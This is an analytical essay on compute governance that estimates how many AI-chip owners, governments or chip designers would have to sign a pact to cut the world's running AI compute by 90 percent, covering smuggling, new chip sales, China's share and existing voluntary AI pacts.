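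Chips in storage aren't running when a shutdown begins, so an agreement could reach a 90 percent cut without including them. They still matter if the shutdown is meant to last a year or two, because an owner that hadn't signed could install them later.

Retired chips have much less effect, because the industry has grown so fast. According to Cuofano, the world had about 2.5 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024. Even if owners had since scrapped all those chips, which they have not, the stock would fall by only an eighth. The hyperscalers held 63 percent of those early chips, so their share of the rest would rise by one point, to 72 percent, and the 90 percent count would fall to 36.

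### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has moved an estimated 660,000 H100e, or 3.3 percent of the world's stock, into China. The chips went from one set of unnamed owners to another, so the effect on the count depends only on how many companies ended up with them.

If Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had bought all of them, the three would own 5.9 percent of the world's AI compute and the 90 percent count would fall to 30. If hundreds of companies had each bought a few hundred chips, none would be large enough to help reach 90 percent, and the count would rise to 53. At the top of Epoch AI's interval, 1.6 million H100e, the counts would be 14 and 103 under the same two assumptions.

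New trade data is evidence of large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't support either of these assumptions. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion had all been spent on GPUs at normal prices, it would have bought about 100,000 to 240,000 H100e, depending on the GPU model. Customs records can show a smuggling route, but the final buyers remain unknown.

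### The sizes of the unnamed owners

The largest uncertainty comes from the companies nobody has listed. The central count assumes their holdings shrink steadily with rank, while the lower bound of 18 assumes eight of them have 200,000 H100e each.

The count could also be much higher. Suppose that every owner outside the top eleven were the size of the neocloud Voltage Park, with 0.12 percent of the stock. The eleven largest would still hold 81.15 percent, so the number of further owners needed would be:

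(90 − 81.15) / 0.12 = 73.75, or 74 companies

That gives a count of 85. Some unnamed owners are surely bigger than Voltage Park, so 85 is probably too high, just as 18 is probably too low. Both counts are consistent with the same world total and the same holdings for every large company, so better estimates of Google's or Microsoft's holdings would not narrow the range. A list of the 30 largest neoclouds with their chip counts would narrow it a great deal.

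### Moving the date to the end of 2026

The ownership estimates are nearly a year old, and the stock has more than doubled since. About 4.5 million H100e were sold in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that quarterly sales grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 26 percent a quarter. Sales in the four quarters of 2026 would then be, in millions of H100e:

5.7 + 7.1 + 8.9 + 11.3 = 33

A second calculation gives the same answer. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, which means that about 13.3 million H100e were sold that year. Multiplying that by 2.5 also gives about 33 million for 2026. Adding the 20 million sold earlier brings the stock at the end of 2026 to about 53 million.

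The count depends on who bought those 33 million. Between early 2024 and the end of 2025, the seven largest owners bought about 80 percent of all new compute. If they bought the same share in 2026, their combined share of the total would rise slightly, to 79 percent, and 37 companies would control 90 percent.

Purchases could instead spread out across more companies. Hyperscale customers' share of Nvidia's data center revenue fell by 13 points in the year to October 2026. If the five hyperscalers' share of all new compute fell by about as much, from 72 to 60 percent, they would own 64 percent of the stock at the end of the year. CoreWeave might keep its 4 percent, and SpaceX, with about 1.75 million H100e, would have 3 percent. Anthropic would enter the list with about 1.4 million H100e of TPUs, or nearly 3 percent. These eight companies would hold 74 percent, and the count would be 51.

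The second possibility looks closer to what has happened, since Nvidia's figures already show the shift and Anthropic has started to acquire its own chips. TPUs slow the change somewhat. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which would be about 22 percent of the quarter's projected sales, the same share as in late 2025. Google still receives many of these TPUs. A count of about 50 at the end of 2026 is therefore more likely than one below 40.

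### Firm at 75 percent, loose at 90, nearly unknown at 99

The reliability of a count depends on the size of the last company needed to reach the threshold. At 75 percent, that company is CoreWeave, which adds more than four percentage points. An error of one point in the combined share of the largest owners changes the count by at most one company.

At 90 percent, the last company counted adds only about 0.17 percentage points, so an error of one point changes the count by about six companies. At 99 percent, the same error changes it by about 20 companies if holdings keep shrinking steadily with rank.

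Smuggling alone could therefore raise the count for 99 percent above 1,500. If 3.3 percent of the world's compute were in lots of 300 H100s, each with a different owner, the other owners would hold only 96.7 percent, and the other 2.3 percent needed to reach 99 would have to come from these small buyers. Under the most favorable assumptions, 27 companies would be enough, so the count for 99 percent is close to a guess.

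The table ranks sources of error by how far each moves the 90 percent count. The smuggling row uses the median estimate, but smuggling would rank first at the top of Epoch AI's interval.

| Source of error | Assumptions compared | 75 percent count | 90 percent count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizes of unnamed owners | A few large ones, or all the size of Voltage Park | 6 | 18–85 |
| Uninstalled chips | Half of small owners' chips idle, or half of hyperscalers' | 5–17 | 13–68 |
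| Smuggled chips | Three large buyers, or hundreds of small ones | 6 | 30–53 |
| Unit | Custom chips gain as much as Nvidia's newest, or nothing | 6–11 | 34–56 |
| Date | End of 2026, with purchases as before or more spread out | 6–9 | 37–51 |
| Double counting in "Other" | After or before the April correction | 6–8 | 41–50 |
| Microsoft's and Meta's shares of Nvidia's sales | Central estimate, or the lower capital spending estimate | 6–7 | 41–47 |
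| Retired chips | All chips sold by March 2024 scrapped, or none | 6 | 36–41 |
| Google's TPUs | 4.5 million or 3.1 million H100e | 6–7 | 39–43 |
| Nvidia's total sales | 10 percent lower or higher | 6 | 40–41 |

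## How many companies would have to sign

At the end of 2025, an agreement to cut the world's AI compute by 90 percent would have needed about 40 companies to sign. That count assumes that every signatory switches off everything it owns and that nobody outside the agreement adds chips. If signatories kept 5 percent of their machines running, about 80 companies would have to sign, and if they kept 10 percent running, every owner in the world would have to.

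Unless credited to a source, the cuts, shares and counts below are own calculations from the ownership estimates for the end of 2025.

### The cut formula

Let s be a signatory's share of the compute stock on the day the cut begins, and f the fraction of its machines that it switches off. Let g be the new compute that starts running elsewhere, as a share of the same stock. With n signatories:

cut = s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ − g

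Google has 25 percent of the stock, so switching off four fifths of its machines would contribute 20 points.

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, so if they shut down fully and nobody added any, the cut would be 71 percent. If CoreWeave and SpaceX also shut down, the cut would reach 78 percent. These seven companies are the largest owners, and all are American. Their shutdown would leave 22 percent of the world's AI compute running, more than twice the 10 percent that a 90 percent cut allows.

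Under the formula, any company with more than 10 percent of the stock can block a 90 percent cut by refusing to sign, even if every other company agrees. Only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each hold that much, but Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX hold 12 percent between them and could block a cut together.

### Machines that stay on

Suppose every signatory keeps 10 percent of its machines running for essential services such as hospitals, so f is 0.9. If the signatories' combined share is S, the cut is 0.9 × S, which reaches 90 percent only when S is 100 percent. If only the seven largest owners signed, the cut would be 70 percent.

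A 90 percent cut lets 10 percent of the stock run, or 2 million H100e at the end of 2025. Companies that haven't signed use up that allowance first, and essential services get whatever is left. Signatories could save some of the allowance by moving hospital work onto machines outside the agreement, since those will be running anyway, but paying for that computing would reward companies for not signing.

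A smaller exemption is much easier to accommodate. If signatories keep only 2 percent of their machines running, they must together hold 90 / 0.98, or 91.8, percent of the stock, which takes about 53 companies.

### Chips made after the start

At the growth rate Epoch AI reports, the industry would sell another 33 million H100e in 2026, or 165 percent of the stock at the end of 2025. If companies holding 90 percent of that stock shut down at the end of 2025 and all the new chips went to others, the world would have 35 million H100e a year later, 75 percent more than before the shutdown.

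That is close to a worst case. The non-signatories would have to pay for all those chips and find about 27 gigawatts to power them, assuming the same ratio of compute to power as in the Abilene buildings. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's data center hub had a combined 15.7 gigawatts in November 2026.

A more realistic assumption is that non-signatories keep buying in proportion to what they own. Companies with 10 percent of the stock would then buy 3.3 million H100e in the first year, adding 16.5 points, and the cut would shrink from 90 to 73.5 percent. To keep it at 90 percent for the whole year, the agreement has to start with more signatories. If G is total new sales divided by the starting stock, the required share is:

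S − (1 − S) × G = 0.9

S = (0.9 + G) / (1 + G)

With G = 1.65, S is 96.2 percent. Over two years, the longest pause Buterin proposed, G rises to about 5.8 and S to 98.5 percent.

| Condition | Share of stock that must sign | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Everything off, no new chips | 90% | about 40 |
| Signatories keep 2 percent running | 91.8% | about 53 |
| Signatories keep 5 percent running | 94.7% | about 80 |
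| Non-signatories keep buying for one year | 96.2% | about 100 |
| Non-signatories keep buying for two years | 98.5% | about 140 or more |
| Signatories keep 10 percent running | 100% | every owner |

The counts, unlike the required shares, assume that holdings shrink steadily with rank, and they get less reliable further down the table. The required shares suggest that an agreement lasting a year or more has to restrict the supply of new chips, because the alternative, signing up another 60 small companies, would be much harder.

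### A cut without Chinese companies

Chinese companies legally bought about 1.13 million H100e through 2025, nearly 6 percent of the world's stock. If they had no other chips, the rest of the world could reach 90 percent without them, but smuggling makes that doubtful. The table uses Epoch AI's median and the two ends of its 90 percent confidence interval.

| Smuggled chips (H100e) | China's share of the stock | Largest possible cut without China | Share of all other compute that must sign for 90 percent |
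|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 94% | 95.4% |
| 290,000 | 7.1% | 93% | 96.9% |
| 660,000 (median) | 9.0% | 91% | 98.8% |
| 1.6 million | 13.7% | 86% | impossible |

Under the median estimate, owners outside China could keep only about 210,000 H100e running in total. If nine neoclouds the size of Voltage Park refused to sign, they would exceed that limit. Nearly every university, research laboratory and business with AI chips would have to take part.

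The cut becomes impossible if smugglers brought in more than 870,000 H100e. That amount is well inside Epoch AI's interval, and a log-normal curve fitted to the upper half of the interval gives a roughly 30 percent chance that smuggling exceeded it. Less smuggling would be enough if the count included the 200,000 H100e from China's smaller chip designers, which Epoch AI's ownership data leaves out. Including them raises China's share to 9.9 percent even with the median estimate for smuggling. Epoch AI's customs data also indicates that about 10 percent of the world's AI compute is in China.

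Leaving out Chinese companies would be a bigger problem politically than arithmetically. If everybody else signed and the cut reached exactly 90 percent, Chinese companies would own nine tenths of the AI compute still running. They would lose access to the machines they rent abroad, which ChinaTalk estimates at about a million H100e, but their rivals would have almost no compute. It is hard to imagine the US government or any large American company accepting that.

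A smaller cut, of 80 percent, would not require Chinese companies to sign. The seven largest owners hold about 78 percent of the compute, and Tesla and a few of the larger neoclouds could probably supply the other two points. But Chinese companies would then own about 45 percent of the compute still running, so the same objection would apply, though less strongly.

### What existing pacts would cover

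No existing pact commits companies to cutting compute, but companies have signed other AI pacts. Measuring how much compute those signatories own shows which large owners have been willing to sign anything together.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the most recent agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026, and President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It asks companies to build internal safety controls, put a dedicated team in charge of them, hire an outside auditor and set up an independent board committee. The signatories were already following several of these practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

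The six companies owned about 39 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google owned 25 percent of the world total, Meta 11 percent and SpaceX 3 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all their chips at the time, and Nvidia has no known large clusters of its own. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle didn't sign, although Stan (2026) reports in *'This is a start'* that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed the text. If every owner in the world except those three companies joined, the largest possible cut would be 65 percent.

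The accord covers more compute if the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent are also counted. With Epoch AI's estimates of both companies' use included, and allowing for the chips that Anthropic rents from Google, the six companies owned or used between 50 and 54 percent of the stock. But the owners of most of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent didn't sign.

The 39 percent figure predates the accord but has probably not changed much. If purchases spread out during 2026 as Nvidia's sales suggest, Google and Meta will have lost a few points by the end of the year. SpaceX's expansion and Anthropic's own TPUs roughly make up for that, so the total is still 39 percent.

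The group hasn't grown since September. The administration's AI task force met the same six signatories in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

A pact on a much less sensitive subject attracted more of the large owners. In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which promises that new data centers won't raise household electricity prices (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). The group includes all five hyperscalers. Counting xAI's chips, which now belong to SpaceX, the signatories owned 74 percent of the stock at the end of 2025.

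The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies first signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, come closest to a promise to stop. Each signatory agreed to define what level of risk would be intolerable and, in extreme cases, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep risks below that level. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records no additions after that month.

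Only five of the 20 signatories are among the seven largest owners of AI compute: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI's successor SpaceX. Together they held 68.5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The other signatories mostly develop models and own little compute. Three are Chinese, but Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent did not sign.

The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, 12 had done so and six had not, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index kept by a group that evaluates AI models. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents that only partly qualified. All five of the large owners had published, so nearly all the compute behind the pact belonged to companies that had kept this promise. The promise was easy to keep, though, so keeping it is weak evidence that they would switch off profitable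 machines.

| Pact | Subject | Large owners that signed | Share of stock, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024–2025 | Safety frameworks | Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, SpaceX (as xAI) | 68.5% |
| Ratepayer pledge, March 2026 | Household electricity prices | The five hyperscalers, SpaceX (as xAI) | 74% |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Internal controls and audits | Google, Meta, SpaceX | 39% |

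CoreWeave signed none of the three. Together, the companies that signed at least one would still be about 16 points short of controlling 90 percent of the world's AI compute.

### Governments as signatories

A list of governments would be far shorter than a list of companies. According to Epoch AI's customs data, the United States has 72 percent of the compute sold since 2022 and China has about 10 percent, so two governments have about 82 percent of it on their territory. In the older and much less complete census by Pilz and colleagues, the two countries' combined share was 90 percent.

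The remaining 8 percentage points would have to come from other countries. If none of them hosted more than 2 percent, at least four more would have to sign, for a total of at least six.

The American and Chinese governments might be enough if they also gave their own companies orders about machines abroad. The seven largest owners and Tesla are American and hold 78.6 percent of the world's AI compute. Chinese companies hold another 9 percent, using the median estimate of smuggling, for a total of 87.6 percent. The 2.4 points still needed to reach 90 percent would have to come from smaller American owners, such as neoclouds, ordinary businesses and the national laboratories. They probably own that much, but nobody has measured it.

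A government's signature also covers owners nobody has identified, which a list of companies can't do. The government would still have to make those owners comply. For example, a Chinese company with 300 smuggled GPUs might not come forward, so its government would have to find it.

### Chip designers as signatories

The list of chip designers is even shorter. Nvidia designed about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or 70 percent, and Google's TPUs account for 19 percent. Amazon's Trainium2 chips bring the total to 94 percent, so three companies designed more than 90 percent of the stock. Nvidia and Google together designed 89 percent, and Nvidia's total would have to be about 2 million H100e higher for their combined share to reach 90 percent.

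The signatories of the White House Accord own 39 percent of the world's AI compute, but two of them designed 89 percent of it.

But Nvidia has no general way to switch off a chip that it sold to Microsoft two years ago. The designers can, however, stop selling new chips. That would protect a shutdown that the owners had agreed to, because it would keep g in the cut formula close to zero, apart from chips already sold but not yet installed.

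If sales had halted at the end of 2025, the world would have 20 million H100e at the end of 2026 instead of about 53 million, or 62 percent less. After two years, the gap would be 85 percent if sales had otherwise kept growing at the same pace. This wouldn't be a cut in Buterin's sense, because existing machines would keep running. A halt would slow the training of much larger models, but it wouldn't help against a dangerous system that could already run on today's chips.

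| Signatories | Shortest list for 90 percent | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | About 40 companies | Switch off existing machines |
| Governments, by location of chips | United States, China and probably several others | Order owners on their territory to shut down |
| Governments, by nationality of owner | United States and China, probably | Order their companies to shut down at home and abroad |
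| Chip designers | Nvidia, Google and Amazon | Stop the supply of new chips |

The most practical agreement would probably combine these lists. The United States and China would require the owners in their countries to shut down, and the main chip designers, including Huawei, would stop deliveries. Huawei designed less than 4 percent of the existing stock, but if it kept selling while the others stopped, it would supply nearly all the new chips.

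### The dispute over voluntary signatures

One critic, whom Coinlive quotes without naming, called Buterin's proposed cut naive because it would need military enforcement, "which clearly won't happen".

Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but said that almost every proposal for dealing with strong AI is difficult to some extent. He thinks his proposal is easier than other kinds of pause because the hardware enforces it. Governments would make the main decisions before the dangerous period began, and a defector would have to manufacture new chips, which would take months of preparation. Under an ordinary agreement, a defector could secretly switch its machines back on.

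This is a good defense of Buterin's own design, in which every machine needs weekly signatures from international bodies. It doesn't help an agreement among today's owners, because their chips don't need signatures to run. A company that left the agreement could restart its existing machines almost immediately.

A company with 0.17 percent of the original stock would also have a strong reason to leave. After a 90 percent cut, it would have 1.7 percent of the compute still running, ten times its earlier share, without buying a chip. The signatories' former customers would be looking for machines to rent, and the company would gain more if the other companies complied more fully.

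The White House Accord gives the critics some support. Mark Zuckerberg came up with the idea at a state dinner and had a draft about a week later, which shows that a few chief executives can agree quickly. But as Stan notes, the one-page text set no penalties or timeline. Two of the four largest owners still didn't sign it, even though an audit would cost them far less than a shutdown.

Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, both described the accord as a start, and the government has since added deadlines. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies are due to hire their auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A voluntary pact can therefore become more demanding after companies sign it, but it is less clear whether it can become binding. Basu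 reports that the text refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations.

The critics are right that an agreement signed only by companies would probably not hold, but a cut would not necessarily require military force. Companies under American or Chinese jurisdiction probably own close to 90 percent of the world's AI compute, and both governments could use ordinary law to make them comply. Force would become an issue mainly if a third country sheltered a large number of machines, or if the United States or China refused to take part. The main obstacle is therefore getting the two governments to agree and to trust each other to comply.

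Registering AI hardware and verifying its location in advance would make compliance easier to check. Windows Central reported that Buterin mentioned existing proposals to do this. A register would also list the smaller owners, which no current estimate does.

His hardware lock would take longer. If every AI chip sold from the start of 2027 had one, about 53 million H100e of older chips would still lack it. The total stock would have to reach 530 million H100e before locked chips made up 90 percent of it. At the current growth rate, that would happen around the middle of 2029, or somewhat sooner if owners scrapped their oldest chips.
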